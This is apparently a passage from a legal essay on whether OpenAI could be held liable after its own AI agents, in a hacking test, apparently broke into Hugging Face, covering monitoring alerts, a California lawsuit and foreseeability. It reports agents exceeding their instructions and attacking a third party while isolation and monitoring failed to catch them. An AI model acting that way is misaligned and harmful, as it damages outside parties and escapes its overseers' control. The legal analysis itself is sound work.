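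Whether anyone at OpenAI ignored a red flag depends on what the monitoring showed at the time. If an alert reached an employee who could have stopped the test and did not, the case would resemble that of the branch manager who left his exception reports unopened. If the system recorded the messages but alerted nobody, the fault would lie more in the procedures, and the company would have trouble satisfying clause (i). By OpenAI's account, it identified its own agents as the likely attackers about a week after the attack ended, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. OpenAI would have to explain why procedures meant to detect such harm took so long, though the delay does not prove that they were unreasonable.

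Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over several alleged cyberattacks, including this one. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. The case does not depend on a supervision statute like the one for brokers, but the court may have to decide whether the safeguards were adequate, which is close to what clause (i) would require a regulator to decide.

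Other companies now have more warning than OpenAI had in July. Blycha and colleagues argue, mainly from Australian and English cases, that a company need only foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. On their view, published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions mean that a company ought to know similar harm is possible. If American courts agree, a company that runs a large hacking test after the Hugging Face incident and relies on isolation alone will struggle to argue that it had no warning.
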